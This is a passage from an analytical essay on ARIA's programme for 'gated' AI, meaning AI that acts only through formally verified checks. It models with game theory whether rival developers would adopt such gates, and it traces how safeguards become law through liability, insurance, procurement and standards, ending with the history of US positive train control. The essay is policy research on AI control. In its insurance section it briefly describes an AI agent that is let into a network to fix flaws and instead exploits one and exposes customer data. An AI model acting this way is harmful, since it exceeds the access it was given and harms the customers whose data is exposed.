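Cybersecurity was an odd next choice for ARIA. In its 2024 call, ARIA described verified software as highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper but excluded it because AI researchers already regarded it as possible and valuable. Two years later, verified software became the programme's main application. Dalrymple told ARIA in an interview that he made the change because AI might change society sooner than he had expected and because results come faster in information technology. His leading idea at the time was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over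 dedicated wires now use the internet.

The May 2026 call offered £20 million for three to six development teams and one team of attackers. The developers spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and everyone then spends a week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attackers are included because a specification can omit a real route of attack, however good the proof. ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

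ARIA's project budgets give some idea of how AI has changed the cost of verification. ARIA expected a typical project to employ two to four people and spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. Over 10 to 15 months, computing could take £1 million to £1.6 million of a total budget of about £2.5 million to £3.5 million. It would then be one of the largest expenses in work whose costs were once almost entirely specialists' salaries.

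Security software meets some of the four conditions. ARIA argues that an attacker who can only send data over a network has a limited number of ways in, so engineers can write down how the software must behave and prove that it never does anything else. The losses from attacks are also large. In its call, ARIA values a robust defence at a trillion pounds a year or more, though this figure rests on a broad estimate of worldwide cybercrime and an assumption that 30% to 40% of the damage comes from purely technical attacks. But much of that damage falls on people who did not choose the software, and those who do choose it have plenty of unverified alternatives, many of them free.

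ARIA is trying to get around this by judging teams partly on their plans for adoption. One route is to contribute the verified code to an existing open-source project, so users receive it in an ordinary update without having to choose it. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's public case for the plan, compares the ambition to the worldwide effort to fix the Y2K date bug. That effort had a deadline nobody could move, which made it much easier to get managers to pay.

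If these projects succeed, they will be good evidence that AI can make verified software affordable. Except for the work on containing agents, they will provide little evidence about whether a hospital or grid operator would buy an AI that acts only through a gate. Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems and has left open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027.

### Whether a gate opens a market

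In many safety-critical fields, firms cannot use unreliable AI at all, so a gated system has no ungated AI to compete with. This gives supporters of gates a good reply to the charge that checking makes AI uncompetitive. Ammann writes that because society cannot verify AI, it fails to prevent security incidents and also fails to adopt useful applications.

HASH's leaders compare the effects of a 1% error rate in two products. A sales tool that gets one name in a hundred wrong causes a little embarrassment, but a medicine delivery system that is 99% accurate can leave a hospital without a drug. Longer processes are also more likely to fail. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step process correctly about 90% of the time but a 50-step process only about 61% of the time.

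The cost formula gives the same answer. In the earlier example, an operator who paid for all the harm lost 1.0 per task with ungated AI, so it would never have used it. Its real choice is between gated AI and its present method. The expected profit per gated task is

v·s·d − p1·h·L − c·k − F/N,

which came to 5.1. Suppose the present method earns 2. Gated AI is then clearly better, and it stays better even if the computing multiplier k doubles from 2.4 to 4.8, which lowers its profit to 2.7. Refusals are more dangerous. If the gate lets through only half of the successful tasks, the profit falls to 0.6 and the operator keeps its present method.

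The Paris metro is the best historical support for this argument. Proof helped RATP run trains closer together on one line and without drivers on another, rather than slowing down an existing business in unproved driverless trains. Both changes were worth a great deal of money.

But firms have other ways to become comfortable with AI. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities without a formal proof that its cars drive safely, relying instead on extensive testing, driving records and layers of engineering safeguards. US regulators have also cleared hundreds of medical devices that use AI without such proofs. In both of these safety-critical fields, regulators accepted evidence that falls well short of a guarantee. As ungated AI becomes more reliable, more fields may accept similar evidence, and ungated systems may soon compete in markets that only gated AI can serve today.

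Firms also hold back for reasons other than reliability. HASH found that large organisations have settled ways of working and can be slow to change them, whatever the technology. A gate doesn't solve that problem, and it adds work. A company whose procedures are mostly unwritten has to write them down before anyone can verify an AI against them, whereas it can try an ordinary AI assistant right away.

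So the argument seems right about some fields, but it fits the view of gates as a specialist safeguard at least as well as it fits hopes of general adoption. How many fields it covers will depend partly on who accepts the proofs. Ammann observes that a proof is valuable only to the extent that others will act on it. Airbus could use proofs to save on testing because aviation regulators agreed to count them. The maker of a gated grid controller would need a regulator or insurer to do something similar. Otherwise, its certificate would add an expense without replacing any of the tests the customer already requires.

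## Whether rival developers would agree to use gates

A company racing to build the most capable AI faces a harder choice than a grid operator, because the value of its gate depends on what its rivals do. If it alone accepts the delay from using a gate, it may lose the race to an ungated rival and still suffer any disaster that rival causes. In the first plan for ARIA's programme, Dalrymple argued that if gates were good enough, rivals could agree to use them out of self-interest. He based this argument on a two-player game.

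### ARIA's two-player game

Two developers each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between gated and ungated AI. The main assumptions are these:

- Winning the race with ungated AI that causes no accident is worth 1. An accident is worth 0 to both developers, whoever causes it.
- If the winner's AI is ungated, the chance of an accident is 50%. If it is gated, the chance is 0.6%.
- Developers who make the same choice each win half the time. A developer who gates against an ungated rival wins 5% of the time.
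- The loser to an ungated rival keeps 10% of the winner's value. The loser to a gated rival keeps at least 99%, because Dalrymple expects a gated project to share its benefits among many countries.
- The restriction to gated AI lasts T years. By then, gated AI is supposed to have strengthened the world's defences enough to make ungated AI safe to use.

During those T years, gated AI yields only a fraction α0 of what unconstrained AI would, the interim value share. Afterwards there is no loss. Over the whole future, gated AI is therefore worth a fraction

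α = α0(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

of unconstrained AI, where γ is the value today of a pound received in a year's time. Dalrymple set γ to 1/1.0533, using the US central bank's interest rate of 5.33%. If AI yields the same value every year, the first T years account for 1 − γ^T of the discounted total and all later years for γ^T.

For a successful programme, Dalrymple assumed T = 10 years and α0 = 16.9%. The first ten years then carry about 41% of the total value and the later years 59%, so α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. The expected payoffs follow:

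- If both gate, each gets 0.994 × 0.66 × 0.995 = 0.66. The last factor averages the winner's full share with the loser's 99%.
- A developer who defects against a gated rival gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 from probably winning, plus 0.03 from occasionally losing to a gated winner, for a total of 0.51.
- A developer who gates alone gets 0.05 × 0.66 from rarely winning and 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 from usually losing, for a total of 0.08.
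- If neither gates, each gets 0.5 × (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.28.

| Developer's choice | Rival gates | Rival does not gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Do not gate | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A developer gets a higher payoff by gating if its rival gates (0.66 against 0.51), but a lower one if its rival doesn't (0.08 against 0.28). The game has two Nash equilibria, in which neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both gate, and in the other, neither does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both developers prefer the equilibrium with gates, but a developer that gates while its rival doesn't gets the lowest payoff of all.

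So each developer has to judge how likely the other is to gate. If p is that probability, gating pays when

0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p),

which requires p to exceed about 57%. A developer who thinks its rival might go either way should leave its AI ungated, even though both would be better off with gates.

### How dangerous ungated AI has to seem

The 50% accident risk is not an estimate. Dalrymple chose it as the least confident position between certain safety and certain disaster. Suppose instead that the developers believe the risk is q and nothing else changes. A developer facing a gated rival prefers to gate when

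0.656 > 0.95(1 − q) + 0.033, or q > 34%.

Facing an ungated rival, it prefers to gate when

0.033 + 0.095(1 − q) > 0.55(1 − q), or q > 93%.

If developers put the risk of disaster above 93%, gating is the best choice whatever a rival does, so they don't need an agreement. Between 34% and 93%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each developer does better gated if the other gates and ungated if the other doesn't. Below 34%, it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better ungated whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both gated. Even an executive who put the risk at 20% would expect a payoff of 0.79 from going ungated against a gated rival and only 0.66 from gating.

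In the model, both developers do better if both use gates, even at zero risk. Without gates, each would get 0.55, less than the 0.66 each gets with them, because the loser of an ungated race keeps so little. This part of the case for gates comes from the assumption about sharing, not from the risk of accidents.

The thresholds also depend heavily on patience. Dalrymple tried a discount rate of 1% as well, to represent concern for the distant future. With T and α0 unchanged, the formula gives these results:

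| Discount rate | α | Joint gating is stable above | Gating is always best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 9% | 90% |
| 5.33% | 0.66 | 34% | 93% |
| 10% | 0.49 | 52% | 95% |

A patient government could find an agreement worth keeping when the risk of an accident is 10%. A company whose investors want a 10% annual return would defect even at a 50% risk, because at that risk the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the discount rate exceeds about 9.5%. The interest rate Dalrymple uses is low for a company that raises money from venture capitalists, so the game probably describes states better than firms.

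### What the programme's targets mean

Dalrymple wanted researchers around the world to agree that gated AI could end the dangerous period in under 15 years while yielding more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value. A chart in a later version of Dalrymple's plan gives the perception at the time as 30 years and 3%. With those values, α is 0.23, so two gated developers would get 0.23 each and two ungated ones would get 0.28 each. Neither developer would want an agreement, which the chart labels deadlock. The chart gives the perception after a successful programme as 13 years and 6%. Those values narrowly make the game a stag hunt, because a developer with a gated rival would get 0.53 by gating and 0.50 by defecting.

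If the restriction lasts exactly 15 years and the interim value share is exactly 5%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting yields 0.50 and joint gating yields 0.48. A programme that only just met both targets would therefore not create the cooperative equilibrium. To create it with a 5% share, the restriction has to end within 14.2 years. If the restriction lasts 15 years, the share has to be at least 8.6%.

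How long gating is required matters much more than what gated AI earns in the meantime. At an accident risk of 50%, joint gating is stable only if α exceeds about 0.505. If the restriction lasts less than 13.1 years, γ^T alone is larger than that, so developers would keep to an agreement even if gated AI earned nothing during the restriction. In the ten-year example, the 16.9% interim share contributes only 0.07 of the α of 0.66. The game therefore mostly supports accepting a temporary loss, and gives little support to the idea that gated AI can compete year after year.

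A permanent restriction would require gated AI to retain far more value. As T grows, γ^T shrinks to zero and α falls to α0, so gated AI would have to yield more than half the value of unconstrained AI. If it yielded less than about 28%, two developers would both rather race. A gate that became a lasting licence to operate would have to meet this higher standard, unless it covered only the few uses where gating sacrifices little value.

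### How fragile the cooperative result is

With the other values fixed, joint gating stays stable until the accident risk of gated AI reaches about 24%, forty times Dalrymple's figure. But if the world model has an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the simple bound from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* cannot rule out a failure rate that high after about 278 steps. The true risk could be far lower, since most errors in a model cause no disaster, but the developers would then be relying on judgement rather than the bound.

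The agreement is more sensitive to the assumption about sharing. It holds as long as the loser of a gated race keeps at least 49% of the winner's value, which is well below the assumed 99% but far above what companies usually give a beaten competitor. If the loser kept only 10%, as in an ungated race, the payoff would be 0.36 for joint gating and 0.48 for defecting, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty between governments might secure a generous share for the loser, but a voluntary agreement between companies probably would not.

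The 5% chance for a lone gater matters most for competitiveness, and Dalrymple kept it fixed however well gated AI performed. Let w be that chance. With an accident risk of 50%, gating against an ungated rival pays when

0.659w + 0.05(1 − w) > 0.275,

so w has to exceed about 37%. Gating is then the best choice whatever the rival does, and the coordination problem disappears. This gives engineers who want to make gates cheap a clear target. A check on database changes that adds a fifth to an agent's costs might leave w close to one half in an ordinary product market. For a proof of a whole system, w could be well below 5% if an ungated rival released 23 versions in the time the proof took, as in the earlier made-up example.

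More players make cooperation harder. Suppose a single ungated rival does as much damage as in the two-player game, and each rival decides independently. Gating is then worthwhile only if the chance that all rivals gate still exceeds 57%, so a developer with three rivals must think each is about 83% likely to gate, and a developer with five rivals about 89%. But real developers would watch each other, so their decisions would be linked, which could make cooperation easier or harder.

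The developers also have to agree about the danger, because the most optimistic one can decide the outcome for everyone. If one developer believes the accident risk is 50% and its rival believes it is 20%, the rival will leave its AI ungated even if the first developer gates. If the more worried developer knows this, it should leave its own AI ungated too, since its expected payoff is 0.28 that way and 0.08 with a gate.

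### Older models of the race

Economists and AI researchers have modelled such races since well before ARIA's programme. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A safe outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e, or enmity, measures how much a team dislikes losing.

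With two teams that know each other's skill, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. By accepting defeat, it would get (1 − e)s. It accepts defeat as long as s is no more than

Δ/e,

so the leader can afford that much safety, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.9, which corresponds to ARIA's assumption that a loser keeps 10%, the leader chooses safety of 0.22 and causes a disaster 78% of the time. Complete safety requires a lead as large as the enmity. In this model, only a developer far ahead of a rival it strongly dislikes losing to can afford to be fully safe, and Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger.

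ARIA's game depends on enmity in a similar way. If the loser to an ungated rival kept 50% instead of 10%, gating would pay once the rival was 41% likely to gate, down from 57%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a version of the older model with any number of firms, n, in which a firm's expected payoff is the expected safety level multiplied by

1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n.

For two firms and enmity of 0.9, this factor is 0.55, which is also the factor used to get ARIA's payoff of 0.28 when neither developer gates. For five firms the factor is 0.28, so the average competitor has much less to gain from the race. A windfall clause, an advance promise to share exceptionally large profits, would reduce enmity and make ARIA's sharing assumption more realistic.

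The 2013 model lets the team with the higher score win every time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, a state with performance k1 beats one with performance k2 with probability

e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive a lead is. If two equally skilled states choose complete safety and no safety, the safe one wins with probability 1/(1 + e^m). ARIA's 5% corresponds to m of about 2.9. At m = 0.5, the safe state would win 38% of the time, just above the level at which gating alone pays in ARIA's game.

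Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also qualified the 2013 paper's surprising finding that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they learn they are close. Public information is therefore safer than private information unless a small lead is very decisive. A gate that reveals a developer's progress could calm a race or intensify it, depending on how close the race is.

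*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can wait and learn more before deploying a technology. According to its summary, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back from risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Bitter rivals that are nearly level are more likely to take the risk.

Making safety easier to achieve can also fail to reduce overall risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a related model by Trager and colleagues, in which firms respond to a safety breakthrough by deploying more capable and riskier systems. This "risk compensation" can cancel the whole benefit. A gate with a fixed limit on risk would be less vulnerable to this than a general improvement in safety methods, as long as firms could not loosen the limit or move the AI to tasks outside the specification.

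The computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors modelled a race in *To regulate or not* (2019) in which developers must complete a number of rounds to win a large prize. Those who skip precautions save money and move s times as fast, but each runs a risk, p, of a disaster in which it loses everything and its rival is unaffected. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same game and measures payoffs per round, so finishing sooner counts as a gain in itself.

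If the final prize far outweighs the other gains and costs, two safe developers each earn about half the prize per W rounds. In the same time, two unsafe developers each earn s(1 − p)/2 of the prize, and an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns s(1 − p) of it. Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones when p exceeds 1 − 1/s, but each would gain by switching to unsafe development unless p exceeds 1 − 1/(2s). If skipping precautions makes development 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 67%. Against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safe development earns more only when p exceeds 78%.

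If unsafe developers are only 5% faster, two developers using the safe method still have to believe the risk is above 52% to stick with it, because in this model even a slight lead wins the whole prize. Coming second is as bad as it is in a market where buyers take the first adequate offer.

### Recent experiments and a darker prediction

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose safe or unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of stopping after each round, for an average of nine rounds. Unsafe development always earned more in the current round but added to a player's risk of losing everything at the end.

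Participants' attitudes to risk only partly explained their choices. Their opponents' actions, their own early choices and the fear of falling behind also drove unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and encourage cooperation as well as address individual risk. Because the participants were not executives with billions at stake, the experiment is better evidence of how fear spreads in a race than of how often real developers would cut corners. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and had leading language models play it. The models tended towards extreme policies, while people's choices varied more, which might matter if companies come to rely on AI for strategic advice.

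*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. A company facing a costly and uncertain investment normally gains by waiting. But if a catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally, the risk doesn't affect their choice between leading and following, so both race however large the catastrophe might be.

ARIA's game produces almost the same result when the rival is certain to be ungated, because a developer that gates alone prevents very few accidents. The difference is that a developer in ARIA's game can prevent a disaster by keeping an agreement with a gated rival. The disagreement is about whether restraint by one side can produce restraint by the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it can, and that the usual view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma is mistaken. It argues that racing is a bad choice even for a self-interested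 country, because it makes opponents more likely to race and because moving fast is risky.

### Rivals that can watch each other

A single simultaneous choice poorly describes companies that release models every few weeks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

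Suppose the risk jumps to a constant rate λ as soon as capability passes the safety level, and profits grow at rate G when both firms race. For two firms level with safety research, advancing together at its pace is worth more than racing for ever if

λ > (1 − g)G.

If G is 10% a year and safety research moves at half speed, restraint is better than racing only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 5% a year. This threshold is more realistic than the 34% for a single gamble, although a 5% annual risk compounds to about 40% over a decade.

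The possible outcomes resemble those in ARIA's game. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, the firms may do either, and at high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research favours restraint, so AI that writes proofs could help by raising g. But if the risk is low enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

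Secrecy discourages restraint because a firm can build a larger lead if it can develop a model internally for some time before its rival notices and responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart. If news travels too slowly in this model, both firms may race until disaster is certain. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be reckless, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race for ever. Faster news can even do harm initially, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

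Gates could help build this trust. Dalrymple wanted the programme's open tools to become the basis of a global system in which developers and governments check the certificates of one another's AI. But a certificate covers only one system, so it cannot show that the company has no ungated model running in another data centre. These agreements collapse because of such secret models.

### What developers and ARIA did in 2026

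Leading developers have described preferences much like those in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

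In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a November statement against the company cited that decision. The game would predict this retreat from a developer that doubts its rivals will follow, since restraint alone yields 0.08 and racing yields 0.28. But a pause is a blunter measure than a gate, and Anthropic may have had other reasons.

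By September, Amodei was calling for companies to pace development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

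Public support of this kind is only weak evidence of what a company will do. In ARIA's game, a developer that intends to gate wants its rival to gate, but so does one that intends to defect, because its payoff rises from 0.28 to 0.51 if the rival gates. Both therefore have reason to praise restraint. A developer's support is more credible when it commits resources to something that would be useless to a defector, such as giving outsiders access to its data centres.

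In 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for gates, and it has since lowered its expectations of an agreement too. In a May 2026 plan, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely" and aims instead to make society more resilient, which needs no agreement. If stronger defences cut the risk from ungated AI from 50% to 30%, the payoff when neither developer uses gates rises from 0.28 to 0.39.

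The same change makes an agreement harder to keep. At 30%, a developer whose rival gates gets 0.70 by defecting and 0.66 by gating, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. ARIA's choice makes sense if the developers were going to race anyway, which now seems more likely. The choice would do harm if they had been close to a deal, because both would still do much better by gating together than in a safer race.

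Developers who want a deal also face US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

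The suit is only an allegation, but it makes it riskier for companies to communicate in the way a stag hunt requires. They can still adopt gates separately, though each then has to guess what the others will do. A common format for safety certificates would probably be easier to defend than a joint decision to hold back products, because it leaves each company free to compete. An antitrust exemption seems unlikely to win support easily. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

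A law that penalises ungated AI would change the payoffs without any agreement between competitors. At an accident risk of 50%, a penalty worth more than 0.19 times the value of winning the race makes gating the best choice whatever the rival does. At 20%, where the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 0.14 times that value would keep two gated developers from defecting, but it would take 0.33 to make a developer gate against an ungated rival. An ordinary fine would be far too small, so a government would need a stronger sanction, such as keeping ungated systems off the market.

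## How a voluntary safeguard becomes a legal requirement

Keeping ungated systems off the market would take a law, and that law would need committed supporters to pass. Courts, insurers, government buyers, standards bodies and competing firms can all help make a safeguard compulsory, though a fatal accident can have more effect than any of them.

### Making operators pay for harm

In the earlier cost example, an operator who paid for only 20% of the harm refused a gate that would have left society 6.1 better off per task. A legislature can respond by requiring the gate, but then it has to decide what counts as a gate and which systems need one. Making operators liable for more of the harm is easier, because they usually know more than lawmakers about which precautions work.

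AI agents are not legal persons anywhere, so the law attributes their actions to their owners, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. A victim may still struggle to prove that anyone was at fault. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that negligence and product-liability law already offer some legal recourse, as Liu reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). But criminal statutes traditionally depend on human intent. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay whether or not it was careless.

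Negligence law can make a precaution almost compulsory before any legislature acts. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though carriers did not generally supply them. If gates for bank payments became cheap and well known, a court could likewise find a bank negligent for not having one. Strict liability would give the bank a reason to install any gate that cost less than the harm it prevented, even if few other banks used it.

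Neither rule works well on a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes. If a company worth 200 causes harm worth 1,000, it pays for at most 20% of the harm, which in the cost example is too little to make the gate worthwhile. Lawmakers can narrow this gap by requiring companies to carry insurance, which also gives insurers some influence over how the AI operates.

### What insurers are doing

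An insurer can charge less for a gated system or refuse to cover an ungated one. With the accident probabilities in the cost example and harm of 1,000, a premium that just covered expected losses would be 10 per task for ungated AI and 1 for gated AI. An operator liable for all the harm would spend 2.9 on the gate and save 9 on its premium. But this only works if the insurer can tell gated systems from ungated ones. If half of its customers use gates and it charges everyone the average premium of 5.5, any customer with a gate can save 2.9 by dropping it.

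Insurers have few past claims for losses caused by AI agents, so the risk is hard to price, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Existing policies may also not cover these losses. A company might let an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit a flaw and expose customer data. A policy written with hackers in mind may not cover that loss, because it involves no conventional hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access. In August, cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their policies applied to such cases. Some executives were also discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many companies at once.

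General liability insurers, which cover claims such as injuries and property damage, seem more willing to exclude AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional clauses from ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. More insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but in July nobody knew how many would adopt them. The insurer Berkley has also introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes.

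Hinton reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) that by November, Erin Kenneally was saying insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it, and that many companies had lost cover without knowing it. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, an exclusion could make a gate more attractive to a business using AI, because the business then pays for accidents itself, but only if it knows about the exclusion and can afford the loss.

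Some new firms tie insurance directly to checks. AIUC audits agents against its own standard and bases the price and availability of cover on the results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that runs the gate knows which customers have one. But it can choose whichever check reduces claims at the lowest cost, which may not be a formal one.

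*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk AI, calls insurance a more powerful lever than regulation alone. It proposes that insurers deny cover to uncertified systems, which would make those systems commercially unusable. But insurers have a mixed record as private regulators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists cases in which they enforced safety codes, audited customers and paid for safety research, and others in which they underpriced risk to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes. For a gate, box-ticking could mean accepting a certificate without examining the world model behind it.

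### Public buyers and technical standards

A government can require gates in its own contracts without passing a law for everyone else. The Paris metro did this when it refused to buy unproved control software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that governments buy only from frontier developers with explicit insurance cover for AI risks, and predicts that clearer responsibility for those risks would make other businesses prefer audited models. If maintaining two versions of a product is expensive, a supplier may sell the government's version to everyone.

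Purchasing rules can also entrench a weak standard, as the "C2 by '92" target did for computer security. A rule that required only "runtime controls" could do the same for AI, because a second language model reviewing the first might satisfy it.

Technical standards become compulsory gradually. Engineers from several companies agree on a method, and firms follow it voluntarily. A law or regulator then treats products that follow the standard as meeting a broader legal duty. Other methods remain legal, but a firm that uses one has to persuade the regulator that it also meets the duty, so most firms follow the standard. DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, developed roughly in this way. The companies that can spare engineers for standards committees are usually large, which gives them some influence over what their smaller rivals will later have to do.

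### Firms that want their rivals to pay

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained one reason in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A costly rule increases a firm's profit if it raises the market price by more than it raises that firm's average cost.

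Suppose a gate costs £1 million a year to maintain, however much work it checks. A company that completes 10 million tasks a year pays 10p per task, while one that completes 100,000 pays £10. If a mandate drives out small firms and the market price rises by 50p, the large company gains 40p per task, or £4 million a year at the same volume, even if the gate never prevents an accident. A company that already runs a gate would gain the full 50p, because the mandate adds nothing to its costs.

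Companies seldom win such rules alone. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how people with very different motives can support the same regulation. In the Independent Institute's summary, Baptists backed bans on alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers earned more when legal sales stopped. In a campaign for mandatory gates, safety researchers would be the Baptists, and the bootleggers would be developers with working gates and companies that sell verification, audits or insurance.

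A rule can serve such interests and still be worth having. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts much of Stigler's argument but says that some regulations improve health or safety on balance, even when they weaken competition. His examples, as Conversable Economist recounts them, include drug approval, which large companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the US banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. A shared public world model would reduce the fixed cost of gates for small firms, so a government could keep the check with less harm to competition.

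### Automatic train-stopping in the United States

Positive train control stops a train automatically when its driver is about to cause a collision, exceed a speed limit or enter a section where people are working. It resembles a runtime gate with a human as the untrusted controller. According to the regulator's analysis, *Positive Train Control Systems* (Roskind, 2009), safety investigators first asked the government to study something similar in 1970, after two commuter trains collided in Connecticut, killing four people.

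For decades, the Federal Railroad Administration declined to require positive train control. The agency told Congress in 1994 and again in 2004 that the safety benefits did not justify the expense. In 2005 it issued a performance standard for railroads that chose to install such systems. Several installed them on selected routes, but the largest freight companies moved slowly because a nationwide system would have cost billions.

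On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles apparently passed a stop signal and hit a freight train head-on. The crash killed 25 people and seriously injured more than 130. Congress gave final approval to a mandate 19 days later, and it became law on 16 October. The crash probably made the final vote much easier, but it did not create the mandate, since the House had passed a version of the bill in 2007 and the Senate had passed its own six weeks before the crash. A 2005 collision at Graniteville, South Carolina, which released chlorine that killed nine people, may have influenced what the law covered. It applies to major freight lines that carry poisonous gases as well as to passenger lines.

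The law left the regulator no choice about issuing the rule, though its own estimates showed that the costs would far exceed the benefits. These are the totals over 20 years, in billions of dollars, at the two discount rates the agency used:

| Estimate | 7% discount rate | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 6.73 | 9.34 |
| Expected cost | 9.55 | 13.21 |
| High cost | 16.25 | 22.54 |
| Safety benefits | 0.44 | 0.67 |

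The expected cost is about 20 times the safety benefits, or about 14 times on the low estimate. These benefits include avoided deaths, injuries, evacuations and environmental damage, whoever would have borne them. A railroad that paid for every accident in full would still have had no safety reason to install the system, so harm to other people cannot justify this mandate on the regulator's figures. Congress doesn't appear to have weighed the costs and benefits. Ellig, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, found no analysis of costs, benefits or alternatives in the congressional hearings and committee reports on the law.

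Supporters could also argue that better communication with trains might cut fuel use by 5%, worth about $440 million a year, and move some freight from roads to safer railways. Roskind calculated that such gains could close the gap in 20 to 25 years, but nobody had yet shown that they were achievable. In its first years, the system might even reduce the number of trains a line could carry, because cautious software brakes early, much as an AI gate can refuse safe actions. Maintenance made up 57% of the expected cost at the higher discount rate, more than installation.

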